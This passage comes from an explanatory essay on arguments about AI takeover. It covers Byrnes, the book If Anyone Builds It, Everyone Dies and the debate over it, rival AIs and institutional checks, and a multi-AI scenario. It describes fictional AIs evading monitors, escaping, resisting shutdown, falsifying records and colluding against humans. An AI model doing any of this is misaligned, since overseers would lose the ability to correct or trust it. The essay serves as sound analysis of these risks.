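If training took two weeks, the company would have its own superintelligence after seven weeks. Real research doesn't divide into such neat steps, and the first group might keep its last few steps secret. Still, a lead of a few months seems more likely than one of years.

Byrnes thinks that would be enough. In the comments he suggested that a superintelligence could earn or steal a lot of money and break into almost every computer system within days or weeks. It could then pay, trick or threaten people into blocking rival AI projects and releasing new diseases. A reader objected that the AI would still depend on human industry, and that any technology that could end that dependence would take at least a year of real-world experiments. Byrnes pointed to the scavenging, solar-powered robots described earlier. The reader accepted that an AI could rebuild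 industry this way, though painfully and slowly. A slow recovery would hardly matter if nobody was left to interfere, so the outcome would depend on whether people or rival AIs could stop the attack in its first weeks.

An AI of roughly human ability would probably fail at that stage. Byrnes's AI would have a much better chance, but only because it would already be superintelligent. He doesn't show that an AI could take over with the ability it has when it first becomes general. If he is right, the AI would not stay at that level for long, even if nobody redesigned it.

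### If language models keep improving

LLMs have improved a great deal since Byrnes wrote his essay. Early in 2026 he said that, if pressed for a guess beforehand, he would probably have expected less of them. He had also stopped saying they would "plateau", since chess programs keep getting better at chess too. But he still thought LLMs couldn't invent new concepts and keep building on them for months or years. If people sealed millions of LLMs in a box for thousands of years without new data, he doubted they would invent science and technology as humans had.

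In July 2026, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes repeated that humans can figure things out in a way that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever". LLMs were producing new results in mathematics by then, but Byrnes argued that mathematicians could understand these results with concepts they already had, so studying one was more like learning a person's name than like spending years on a textbook.

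In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody had found. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. This makes another of his claims look doubtful, that LLMs would help in the search for a new kind of AI only in the way Google or a programming tool does. An AI that can help solve such a problem can presumably help find a better learning algorithm. Byrnes wrote that he wasn't sure he would care if LLMs made the discovery, because he was concerned with what came afterwards. But if they did, AI would have done the research that produced a better AI, so the takeover would involve self-improvement.

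The proof doesn't settle whether LLMs can become superintelligent, since mathematics is unusually easy to check. Byrnes's test was whether LLMs could found a company and bring it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help, and he told a reader that he expected them to fail even 25 years later. The models that Epoch AI tried on its staff's work in November 2026 fell short of an employee, a much lower standard. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that LLMs would probably be the main route to automated AI research if it arrived before 2035, but even he gave only about a 30% chance that developers would reach superintelligence basically by scaling LLMs up.

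A model that could retain what it learned would challenge Byrnes's premise more directly. A reader of *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* pointed to a method that the company Sakana published in February 2026, which quickly turns a document into a change in a model's weights. But storing new information is only part of the problem, because the model also has to judge which of its ideas to keep. Byrnes thought that if it trained on its own conclusions, it would sometimes lock in a mistake, make further mistakes because of it, and become less capable over time.

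If LLMs do become superintelligent, Byrnes's estimates of chips, person-years and team size won't apply, since they describe another kind of AI. The first superintelligence would probably come from one of a few very large companies, after LLMs had done much of the research, and governments would have more warning. His point about fixed designs would still hold, because an LLM that could permanently learn from its own work might become far more capable after its release without anyone redesigning it. The free-energy argument would also hold, but its strength would depend on how much better each new model was than those rival companies already had.

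LLMs could also leave fewer easy targets for a new kind of AI. One reader imagined a world full of moderately capable LLMs that hack and manipulate people, which would be a mess but would have forced people to build better defenses. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to overwhelm such defenses. He also expected it to appear in a world much like 2025, which becomes less likely each year that LLMs improve.

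## A takeover story without self-improvement, and the dispute over it (2025)

Byrnes expects an AI to take over after it has become superintelligent. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a story about an AI that takes over before becoming superintelligent. The story fills three chapters of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The AI is called Sable, and its fictional maker is called Galvanic.

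Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept rapid self-improvement out of the story to show that their argument works without an intelligence explosion. Max Harms explained in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that Sable can't improve itself much and reaches vast superintelligence only well after humanity has lost power. Harms is an alignment researcher at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work.

### How Sable takes over

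Sable starts out as a better version of the AIs before it. Galvanic's engineers have given it a lasting memory and found that it thinks better the more chips it runs on at once. It does most of its reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of English, which makes it more capable but harder to monitor. Other AIs imperfectly translate a little of this reasoning into words.

One night the engineers leave Sable to work on a large set of math problems for sixteen hours. It realizes that new skills would help, and that it can get them immediately by influencing the updates to its own weights. It also works out a plan to escape. Galvanic has trained it not to do this, and has set up AI monitors and honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. But Sable has thought so much about how to think that the monitors no longer recognize its concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the monitors to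 an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning, in English or Spanish, but misses thoughts about electricity and air pressure.

Sable escapes the data center, and its copies collect money, chips and human helpers. They develop drugs and viruses. A pandemic strikes in several waves, and the survivors come to depend on AI for medicine and labor, which gives Sable more chips and machines. It becomes superintelligent and builds the microscopic machines of Yudkowsky's older scenarios only after it controls the planet.

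Sable improves itself on that first night in the everyday sense, but this isn't recursive self-improvement because, as with AlphaGo Zero, the developers designed the training process. Sable can also become more capable by getting more chips. For the AIs that Karnofsky described, extra chips meant more workers of the same ability, but for Sable they also improve its thinking. Stealing computing power can therefore replace some of the gains from redesign, as long as adding chips keeps helping.

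### Why the story is slow

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the story as a forecast. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it "entirely plausible" that Sable would then have easily become superintelligent. They thought readers would find such a quick story harder to believe. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* gives a similar reason for the company's precautions. Without them, readers might have thought that Sable escaped only because the authors were cynical about AI companies.

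These choices are sensible for a popular book, but they mean the story can show only that a takeover without an intelligence explosion is coherent. It can't show that any of the steps is likely, since the authors decided how each one would turn out.

They discuss whether real AI might leap ahead as Sable does in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, and their answer is "Probably." Their main comparison is the nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky had already used in 2013. If each neutron leads to k new ones, then

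neutrons after n rounds = starting number × k^n

Suppose a pile of uranium starts with a million neutrons. After 1,000 rounds it has about 43 left if k is 0.99, and about 21 billion if k is 1.01. A very small change in the pile has an enormous effect, even though the individual neutrons behave as they did before.

But the difference comes from repetition, since after a single round the two piles would hold 990,000 and 1,010,000 neutrons. The obvious counterpart in AI is a loop in which AIs build better AIs, but Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't need such a loop. The comparison therefore gives good reason to expect a threshold for self-improvement but little reason to expect one for generality alone.

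They also point out that a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times as large, and suggest that an AI three or four times larger than today's might or might not cross the threshold. Their own note on model sizes makes this look doubtful. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, about 1,200 times as many, or roughly five successive fourfold increases. The models improved a great deal, but none of these increases gave one developer a permanent lead over the others.

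Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science, which may have been thresholds for humans, might not be for AIs, because AIs have had some knowledge of both from the beginning. They suggest that AIs may instead lack one last piece, perhaps long-term memory, and that a lab's AI could "separate from the pack" once the lab finds that piece. This scenario is more plausible than the comparison with uranium because it needs no feedback loop, but competitors could soon find the piece too, as with any single fix.

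The authors then say that their conclusion depends little on thresholds. They assume only that AIs will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds matter to them mainly as a reason to act early, which they illustrate by noting that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to do the rest.

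### Why an AI might not want a successor

An AI in Sable's position has a good reason not to build something smarter than itself, since the new AI might not share its goals. Salib (2024), a law professor, developed this idea in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* by applying the usual argument for why humans should fear advanced AI to the AIs themselves. Salib imagines an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts dismantling the hardware the old one runs on.

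Giving the successor the same goal may not help. Suppose the first AI gets credit only for paper clips it makes itself. If it copies this rule into its successor, the successor will get credit only for its own paper clips. The two will then compete for steel, and the successor will be better at getting it. An AI that changes itself instead of building a successor faces a similar problem. Salib, posting on a forum as petersalib, pointed out that the changed AI might lose its old goals and would then want to keep its new ones.

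In Salib's account, an AI's decision depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities:

- improving itself;
- recognizing that an improved AI could be a threat to it;
- aligning an improved AI with its own goals.

An AI that can improve itself but doesn't see the danger will probably go ahead. One that sees the danger but can't yet solve the alignment problem will hold back, and one that has solved it can go ahead safely. Salib thinks AIs of roughly human ability will see the danger, as many humans do, but won't be able to remove it. So he predicts that progress will stall for a while near human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

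Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that if AIs can improve themselves, "they probably will", because a smarter AI can better achieve almost any goal. This is consistent with Sable's restraint, because they were describing a time when AIs can change themselves freely, perhaps because they have come to understand their own weights. Sable's restraint, like the pause that Salib predicts, would last only until the AI could improve itself without losing its goals.

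The bigger difficulty is that AIs may not get to choose whether they work on improving AI. In November 2025 KvmanThinking asked on the forum LessWrong whether taking over the world shouldn't be easier for an AI than recursively self-improving. One participant strongly agreed, and expected AI to be able to take over before it could create a more powerful AI that perfectly shared its values. But the participant did not find this reassuring, because once AIs can improve AI, their makers will have them do it. Developers were already using their existing models to help create the next ones. Another participant suggested that the first AIs to improve themselves might simply be the ones that don't care about keeping their values. A reader of Harms's essay also pointed out that an AI built to improve AI designs might not even know that the design it was working on was its own.

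Salib also discusses how competition might push AIs to continue even if they all wanted to stop, as it does human developers. He thinks AIs could cooperate to resist this pressure more easily than people can. But they would have to do it while working for rival companies that could retrain or replace any AI that refused.

An AI that fears successors therefore has to worry about its developers' decisions as well as its own. If they are about to replace it with something smarter, it has a motive to act early, as Yudkowsky expected of an AI facing a new competitor. This fear makes Sable's restraint believable, but it also makes it harder to believe that a real AI could safely wait for a good opportunity.

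### Does the story need a sudden leap?

Clara Collier reviewed the book in the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025. In the first version of her review, *More Was Possible*, she wrote that everything in the book depended on an intelligence explosion, and that the authors hardly explained it, giving it two sentences in the introduction. She also argued that if AI progresses gradually, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

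Harms replied that the intelligence explosion isn't essential. He thought the book's main points would hold however fast AI improved, including that AIs have alien minds, that training can't reliably make them nice, and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to want power. Collier had given the explosion and the microscopic machines a major role in the story, and he pointed out that neither appears until Sable has won. He also noted that continuous progress can be fast. *AI 2027* extended existing trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion.

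Collier agreed in the comments that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate. But she stood by the claim that the story makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first general AI and the systems before it. As she read it, Sable wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape, and with a plan that lets it take over the world in months. She then revised the review to refer to fast takeoff instead of an intelligence explosion, and noted Yudkowsky's objection that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff either. Collier still disagrees with him, because without some radical discontinuity she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

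Other readers argued over whether Sable's night is a leap. One said that Sable only has more of the general ability it always had, which is to look at problems and try things until something works. Another quoted the book to show that earlier AIs had already thought about how to avoid retraining, and pointed out that Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had invented its reasoning in numbers. This reader also listed three advances that separated GPT-5 from GPT-4: training with tools such as web search, training on hard problems with a private scratchpad for reasoning, and large amounts of AI-generated data. The reader thought that, by that standard, Sable was somewhat more abrupt than current trends suggest, but not magic. A third reader accepted the corrections but thought Collier's point still held, since Sable's new way of thinking makes it more capable and breaks the monitoring at the same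 time.

Collier is right about the story, because even if its ingredients are ordinary, Galvanic can contain Sable in the evening but not by the morning. Harms is also right that recursive self-improvement doesn't cause this leap. The story is therefore a fairly pure case of takeover through sudden generality, much like the sharp left turn that Soares described in 2022. It doesn't settle whether the book's argument also needs the leap.

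Some of that argument is true by definition. Harms wrote that the "It" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, so if people build one, it will take over. Collier replied that a misaligned superintelligence might not be capable of this. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs are better than human experts but can't take over alone, and thinks the outcome in that range depends on how people respond, including with the help of other AIs. She also doubted Sable's biology, because the biologists she had asked thought such work would need many slow experiments.

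The exchange also shows why critics find it hard to identify exactly what this case argues. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that people who fear AI have no standard argument that anyone could respond to. Collier attacked an argument that MIRI had made for years, then learned that the book was not supposed to depend on it. Changing an argument is legitimate, but the new version has to support its conclusion without relying on the old one.

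### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test." They reason in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* that AIs weak enough to study safely will differ in many critical ways from the first AIs powerful enough to put humanity past a point of no return. Harms compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. People may know a lot about spacecraft, but if they have time for only one attempt and it fails, they won't be able to apply what they learned from it.

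A reader of Harms's essay objected that developers get only one chance if foom happens. In that case, a company's experimental AI quickly becomes able to take over the world, and the company can't correct its mistakes afterwards. If ability instead grows gradually, and control passes to many AIs over a long time, developers can release an imperfect system, see how it fails and fix the next one. They had done this with "Sydney", a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became hostile and jealous in conversations in 2023.

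Another reader replied that the argument concerns a "sufficiently critical try", meaning an AI so powerful that people lose control of the world if they have failed to align it. Any number of harmless failures can come before that. This reader thought someone could answer the argument by claiming either that no critical try will ever come, because society will always be able to contain a misaligned AI, or that earlier AIs will have done enough useful alignment work for people to succeed on the first critical try. The objector held that no critical try would come.

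The philosopher William MacAskill put more hope in help from earlier AIs. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that collects reviewers' complaints about the missing leap, quotes him. He imagines people aligning or controlling an AI slightly below human level, then working with it to align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. He expects it to take months or years to get from AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence. He thinks the book skips this period, when people could use huge amounts of AI labor and would learn what the first superintelligences will be like.

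MacAskill also quotes Christiano, who agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try but says they can learn something from experiments and failures before it. He is right, so having only one chance doesn't by itself make success unlikely. Surgeons get one chance at each operation, and they mostly succeed because they have practised on similar enough cases.

Gradual progress doesn't remove the danger either. To use invented numbers, suppose developers release ten AIs in a row that are each powerful enough for a failure to be irreversible, and each has a 5% chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is

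1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If people learn enough from each AI to halve the risk from the next, the total risk is only about 10%. The safety benefit of a slow takeoff therefore depends on whether lessons from one AI still apply to its successor.

The main reason to think they might not is deception, which Yudkowsky had already raised against Christiano in 2021. One reader of *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* argued that earlier AIs might have wanted to take over all along and hidden it, so the first version able to succeed would be the first real test of whether anyone had detected the problem. Another reader cited the space shuttle *Challenger* as a sudden engineering failure. Rubber seals in one of its boosters had become too cold to hold back hot gas, and the leak destroyed the whole vehicle.

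The post's author replied that such a failure might happen, but that the book's argument requires it to be almost certain. An AI would have to have bad goals, hide them through every test and then succeed at its first attempt, and doom is nearly certain only if each of these has a probability well over 90%. Harms partly conceded the point. He told Collier that the book doesn't prove superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, but that he hoped it would persuade people the danger is extreme.

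### Losing control without a single winner

Humans could lose control of the world without any sudden leap. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for a day when an attack would succeed. In a supplement passage that Harms quotes, they call it "a hard call" whether one dominant AI will emerge. Harms sees no reason why several AIs couldn't take off roughly in parallel. But he believes Yudkowsky's best guess is still a takeoff so rapid that the first AI seizes everything.

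People might also fail to notice passing the point of no return. One reader remarked that by 2025 the stock market depended so heavily on AI investment that people were already citing this as a reason not to ban further development. If each year of gradual progress makes stopping more expensive, people may lose the chance to correct mistakes long before any AI openly takes power.

None of this shows that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If ability rises in small steps, the most capable AI always has competitors that are only slightly weaker, and it has to defeat them or get them to join it. Sable avoids this problem because its ability leaps ahead and its copies stay loyal to one another throughout the takeover. Collier thought the authors should have justified that loyalty. An AI that won't build a successor for fear that the successor would have different goals should also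 worry that its own copies' goals will diverge as they go on learning separately.

The book also gives a reason to expect competitors. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that Galvanic might notice the danger and stop the run, but reply that another company with fewer precautions would then go ahead. They also imagine foreign spies stealing a copy of Sable. They use these possibilities to show that one careful company can't save the world, but a company close behind could also make Sable's lead time shorter than its conversion time. The rival AI might be just as dangerous to humans, and the two might cooperate, but Sable could no longer count on winning alone.

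The reader who rejected the idea of a critical moment compared the gradual case to genetically engineering people so that each generation is a little healthier and more intelligent than the last. At some point the engineered people could probably seize power in a coup, but this reader thought they would more likely rise through ordinary careers until they ran most companies and governments. Everyone else might then have lost control of the future for good, even though no single engineered person was ever strong enough to rule the rest.

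## Rival AIs and human institutions as a check (2024 to 2026)

A close rival protects people from a misaligned AI only if it can resist that AI and does so. Critics who expect one of several similarly capable AIs to be misaligned need both conditions to hold. Suppose several AIs are only a few months apart in ability, and one of them has the goal of taking over the world.

### One step ahead

Christiano had argued that a slightly weaker AI would come before any AI able to take over. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers what this might mean for a contest between the two. The paper opposes a race between states to build artificial general intelligence, and it describes AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Supporters of a race seem to assume that some level gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone below it, even those one level down.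 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an AI might easily defeat today's AI but not an AI one level behind it. Winning might require, for example, being at level 30 when opponents are at level 15.

If both sides progress at the same steady pace, then

gap in levels = months behind × levels gained per month

If a rival is three months behind the leader and both gain one level a month, the rival is at level 27 when the leader reaches level 30. If both gain five levels a month, it is only at level 15. Only the faster pace makes the gap decisive, and in the older argument that pace came from self-improvement. Without self-improvement, anyone who expects a takeover has to believe that crossing the generality threshold adds about fifteen ordinary levels at once.

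Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also gave reasons why followers might stay close to the leader. Catching up can be easier than moving ahead, partly because a follower can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model. States can also steal the leader's model. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level would keep out even the best-equipped states.

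They were writing about competition between states, though. Theft has a different effect when the AI itself is the danger, because a state that steals a misaligned AI gets its goals along with its abilities. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, treats copies of an AI as one agent if they work towards the same outcome in the world. By that standard, the thief closes the gap with the other state but also gives the misaligned AI a base in a second country, and only an AI with different goals could act as a check on it.

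A rival may not have to catch up completely. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, pointed out that competitors don't need the means to dominate the world. They only need something that blocks the leader, which usually takes less time to build. This changes the comparison between lead time and conversion time. The leader can win if

conversion time < lead time + rival's time to build a defense

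Suppose the leader has a six-month lead and needs nine months for conversion. A rival that can build a defense in two months is ready in month 8, before the leader finishes, but one that needs four months is ready in month 10, after the leader has won. Wu's point therefore helps the critics most where defenders can respond quickly, for example by repairing the software an attacker is exploiting, and less against a new disease.

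Wu also thought rival AIs might protect humans without caring about them. If one AI stood to gain more than the others from exterminating people, the others would have a reason to interfere. This is a weak safeguard, because it lasts only as long as human survival suits the other AIs. AIs that fight one another might also destroy cities and power stations.

### What institutions can do

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to kill everyone and take over the world. As long as they succeed, human survival doesn't depend on any one AI's motives. He would do this by keeping power widely distributed and improving defenses as AI improves, which should also leave a new AI less of the "free energy" that Byrnes described. But an AI's chance of taking over could rise gradually from one model to the next, so people might not know when they had failed.

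Governments and companies start with large advantages. They own the chips, data centers and power stations, and governments also make the laws and command the police and armed forces. Some of these advantages work only if somebody notices the danger in time:

| Means | Possible effect | Does anyone have to notice the danger first? |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on who can buy advanced chips | Limits how many copies a misaligned AI can run | No, if the controls are already in force |
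| Secure software and early detection of new diseases | Closes some routes to power | No, if the defenses already exist |
| Cutting off electricity or network access | Stops the copies in a particular data center | Yes, and people must know where the copies are |
| Courts, police and banks | Seize property, arrest helpers and freeze accounts | Yes |
| Sabotage or military attack | Stops a project in another country | Yes, and a government must accept the risk of war |

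An AI planning a takeover would therefore rely on what *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls covert capabilities, which are useful only while they stay secret. One example is a hidden swarm of drones at an AI laboratory. A government could send soldiers to seize the swarm, but only after discovering it.

Competition could make discovery more likely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favor of many AI developers, suggests that a central organization would put less effort into testing its AI than a community would, and so would be easier for the AI to deceive. But outsiders can test only the models they have access to, and a company may keep its most capable one to itself.

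Stopping a project in another country is harder than shutting down a domestic one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed escalating from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centers. They expected states with these capabilities to deter one another from trying to build superintelligence, and called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

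A state can't sabotage a project it hasn't detected, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw other weaknesses in deterrence through sabotage. Better security might make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving only missiles. A state might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed a secret project was running there. Deterrence also works only on leaders who already believe others will attack. It can only delay progress, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centers. Deterrence would be nearly useless against the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, since spies would have to find about ten chips.

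Leaders may also refuse to use force when they can. Early in the Cold War, some senior American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could retaliate in kind. President Eisenhower objected that there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." A government that learned of a dangerous AI abroad might hesitate for the same reason, especially if its experts disagreed about how dangerous the AI was.

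### Defenders who depend on AI

Even a government that notices the danger may be at a disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attack is often easier than defense. An attacker needs only one weakness, and a misaligned AI could choose whichever field had the most weaknesses, while defenders would have to protect every field.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was more optimistic. In his 2025 response to *AI 2027*, he objected that the scenario lets the leading AI's abilities rise quickly while everyone else's stay roughly where they are. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a forum discussion of his essay, quotes his advice that defenders should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. He meant that they should focus more on making targets hard to harm and less on central surveillance and control, which a powerful AI could seize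 and use to attack.

This is good advice for a danger that might go unnoticed, since armor works without a warning, but somebody has to pay for it in advance. A reader in the same discussion doubted that anyone would, because even the Covid-19 pandemic had not led governments to stop laboratories from making viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in fast defenses.

Defenders will also need AI to build and run much of this protection. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used, compared defenders on her blog Planned Obsolescence to police who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software companies already need AI to repair flaws as fast as other people's AI finds them. If one company's AI moved far ahead of the rest, other systems might not be good enough to defend against it, and people would have to rely on that company's AI to protect them from itself.

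Cotra expects rapid self-improvement to open a gap between the leading AI and its rivals, but a generality threshold could create the same gap while only one AI had crossed it. If that AI were misaligned, governments might still give it control of their defenses because it was the best system they could buy. Cotra considered keeping several companies at the same level, but a tighter race would leave each less time for alignment work.

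People may be able to avoid some of this dependence. Carlsmith suggested using AI that only answers questions, and ordinary tools whose behavior people can check for themselves. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes seL4, an operating system core that isolates the parts of a computer so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't gain control of them all. Its designers proved this isolation mathematically, and vehicles running seL4 withstood hackers in a test by DARPA, the American military research agency. A government could rely on such a proof without trusting the AI that helped write the software. But such proofs cover only the software, so they can't stop someone from persuading the operator to unlock it.

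### Deals between AIs

Rival AIs might also decide not to resist a takeover. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He expected them to cooperate and leave people out, because they could predict each other's behavior by reasoning about each other's code, which people could not do reliably. A group that bargained like this might act much like a single AI.

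Carlsmith saw a similar problem with his own aim. Suppose only AIs B, C and D are powerful enough to stop AI A from taking over. A then can't take over alone, but the four together may be stronger than everyone else. The more people depend on AIs to restrain other AIs, the more they have to lose if those AIs cooperate.

For this to happen, the rivals must have some reason to join. An aligned AI would refuse and report the plot, so it matters whether the AIs are misaligned for separate reasons or for the same one. To use invented numbers, suppose each of four companies has a 30% chance of producing a misaligned AI. If the causes are independent, the chance that all four do so is

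0.3^4 ≈ 0.8%

If one shared flaw in training causes every failure, the chance is 30%. Cotra thinks developers will probably train their AIs in broadly similar ways, which makes a shared failure more likely. She also thinks misaligned AIs running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate against both governments even if their goals differed.

A misaligned AI could still prefer to help people. Suppose a joint takeover has a 10% chance of success and the AI would get half of what the plotters won. If it cares only about its expected share of the world's resources, the plot is worth

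10% × 50% = 5%

If the AI fully trusted a promise of 6% for exposing the plot, accepting it would be better than joining the plot. If the AI thought there was only an even chance that people would keep their word, the promise would be worth 3%, and the AI would join the plot. People might therefore be able to turn some misaligned AIs against others, but only if they could make promises that an AI had reason to believe.

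The plotters have to trust one another too, and AIs that had only just become general might find this as hard as people do. Yudkowsky's argument is about superintelligences, and weaker AIs might not be able to read one another's code well enough to know whether a partner would betray them. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* recommends designing AI assistants that can read each other's code so that people can reach agreements more easily, but this could also make it easier for the assistants to conspire.

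Developers can try to keep their AIs from communicating without supervision. Carlsmith thinks this could be an important defense against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but doubts it would stop highly superintelligent ones. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs might not need to communicate. Two criminals who know each other well can agree to say they were in a café and then separately invent matching details. AIs that understood one another even better might each work out the whole plan and expect the others to do the same.

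Timing an attack or dividing the world in this way would be difficult. But an AI that people use as a monitor can help a conspiracy just by not reporting what it sees, which takes much less coordination.

### A scenario with several superhuman AIs

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a detailed scenario of such a contest. It changes two main assumptions of the group's earlier *AI 2027*: the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, now has two competitors only a month behind, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists when the government orders OpenBrain to shut it down. The new scenario keeps the intelligence explosion but also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government is somewhat more competent, and that AIs' powers of persuasion matter more.

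Agent-4 expects its developers to discover its goals, so it secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. China's leading AI is misaligned too, and the two agree to work together. In the United States, a whistleblower reveals the evidence against Agent-4. The government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's AI, test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly identifies the danger, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The human experts can't be sure which AI is telling the truth, but they judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

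China's leading AI company then decides to freeze its copies of Agent-4 too, but Agent-4 secretly copies itself to computers around the world before the shutdown is complete. It later publishes its own weights and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. The United States threatens sanctions and offers other countries a share of its computing power if they accept inspections, but more than a dozen governments refuse and start using Agent-4. It gains control of weapons in some of these countries and helps terrorists make viruses. Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over. The United States has much more computing power, which will soon put Elara-3 far ahead of them.

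An Iranian drone attack on an American company's data center nearly starts a world war. When the United States responds with restraint, the two misaligned AIs offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe, half for the Chinese AI and a quarter for Agent-4. Elara-3 accepts the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies, and the White House approves. The three AIs then design a fourth to enforce the agreement. Governments elsewhere think they are signing an ordinary arms control treaty.

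In this story, no AI ever gains a decisive strategic advantage and humanity survives, but the check works because one of the competing AIs is aligned. Steven Veld, who wrote the story, says this is partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. He also thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war and an attempted takeover. Kokotajlo, who worked on both scenarios, found the sequence of events a bit too fast and optimistic, though he said similar things often happened in the group's role-playing exercises.

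The misaligned AIs settle for a deal because the intelligence explosion will soon let Elara-3 surpass them, with help from over 300,000 automated researchers. Without self-improvement, Elara-3 would pull ahead more slowly, and the misaligned AIs would have more time to gather weapons and allies. People would also have more time to find these AIs, so leaving self-improvement out wouldn't clearly favor either side.

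Veld thought aligned and misaligned AIs would each have some advantages. An aligned AI benefits from telling the truth and from the support of people who believe it. A misaligned AI can break laws, harm people and act without asking permission. Agent-4, for example, helps criminals so that governments will want its help in fighting crime. Human support is valuable because people still control most of the chips, but they have to work out which AI deserves it.

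### Losing control without a single winner

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AIs could disempower humanity:

- One AI could take over by itself.
- Several AIs could take over if they coordinated, and they are able to do so.
- Several AIs that all sought power within a short period would disempower people even without coordinating.
- Several AIs that did this over a long period would have the same effect.

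Strong rivals can rule out a takeover by one AI without removing the other three dangers. Countries already face a similar risk from their armies, since one general usually can't seize power alone but the whole army often could.

AIs that never communicate might still act at about the same time. A war or natural disaster could make it easier for all of them to seize power. If one rebelled openly, others might join because they expected it to win, or because they feared that its defeat would leave them worse off.

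Suppose there are 20 misaligned AIs, and people can contain two revolts in a month but not three. If each AI has a 0.5% chance of revolting in an ordinary month, independently of the rest, the chance of three or more revolts is about 1 in 7,500. If a war raises each AI's chance to 20%, the chance of three or more is about 79%. The balance could therefore hold for years and then fail within a month. Carlsmith thinks revolts that are spread over a longer period are easier to survive, because people have time to recover from one before the next begins.

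People could also lose control without any revolt. Citing a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how competition may push people to rely on AI more and more, until society no longer responds to human feedback and control. This could happen even if every AI does what its users intend. A company that insists on human managers might lose business to one that lets AIs make the decisions, and a government might fear that its armed forces would fall behind in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of a gradual erosion of control.

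Rival AIs offer little protection here, because competition drives the process. Distributing power among many companies and states makes it harder for one AI to take over, but it also means anyone who slows down to keep people in charge may fall behind. If AIs were running a country's hospitals, ports and power grid by the time its government became worried, the government might be unable to switch off the data centers without causing a disaster, even if it owned them and had the legal right to do so.

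## Large gains and narrow leads in practice (2026)

AI's rapid improvement in 2026 provides some evidence on both lead time and conversion time. Whether or not any current model has crossed the generality threshold, the year's leaps show how quickly rivals catch up and how much a new ability benefits whoever has it first.

### A leap on unfamiliar games

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games for testing whether an AI can learn something new. The AI sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and a list of permitted moves, but not the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people playing for the first time, and 100% means it finished every level at least as efficiently as they did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines general AI as a system that can acquire any skill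 a human can, as efficiently as a human. This definition is close to the idea of a generality threshold, although the games test only a small part of it.

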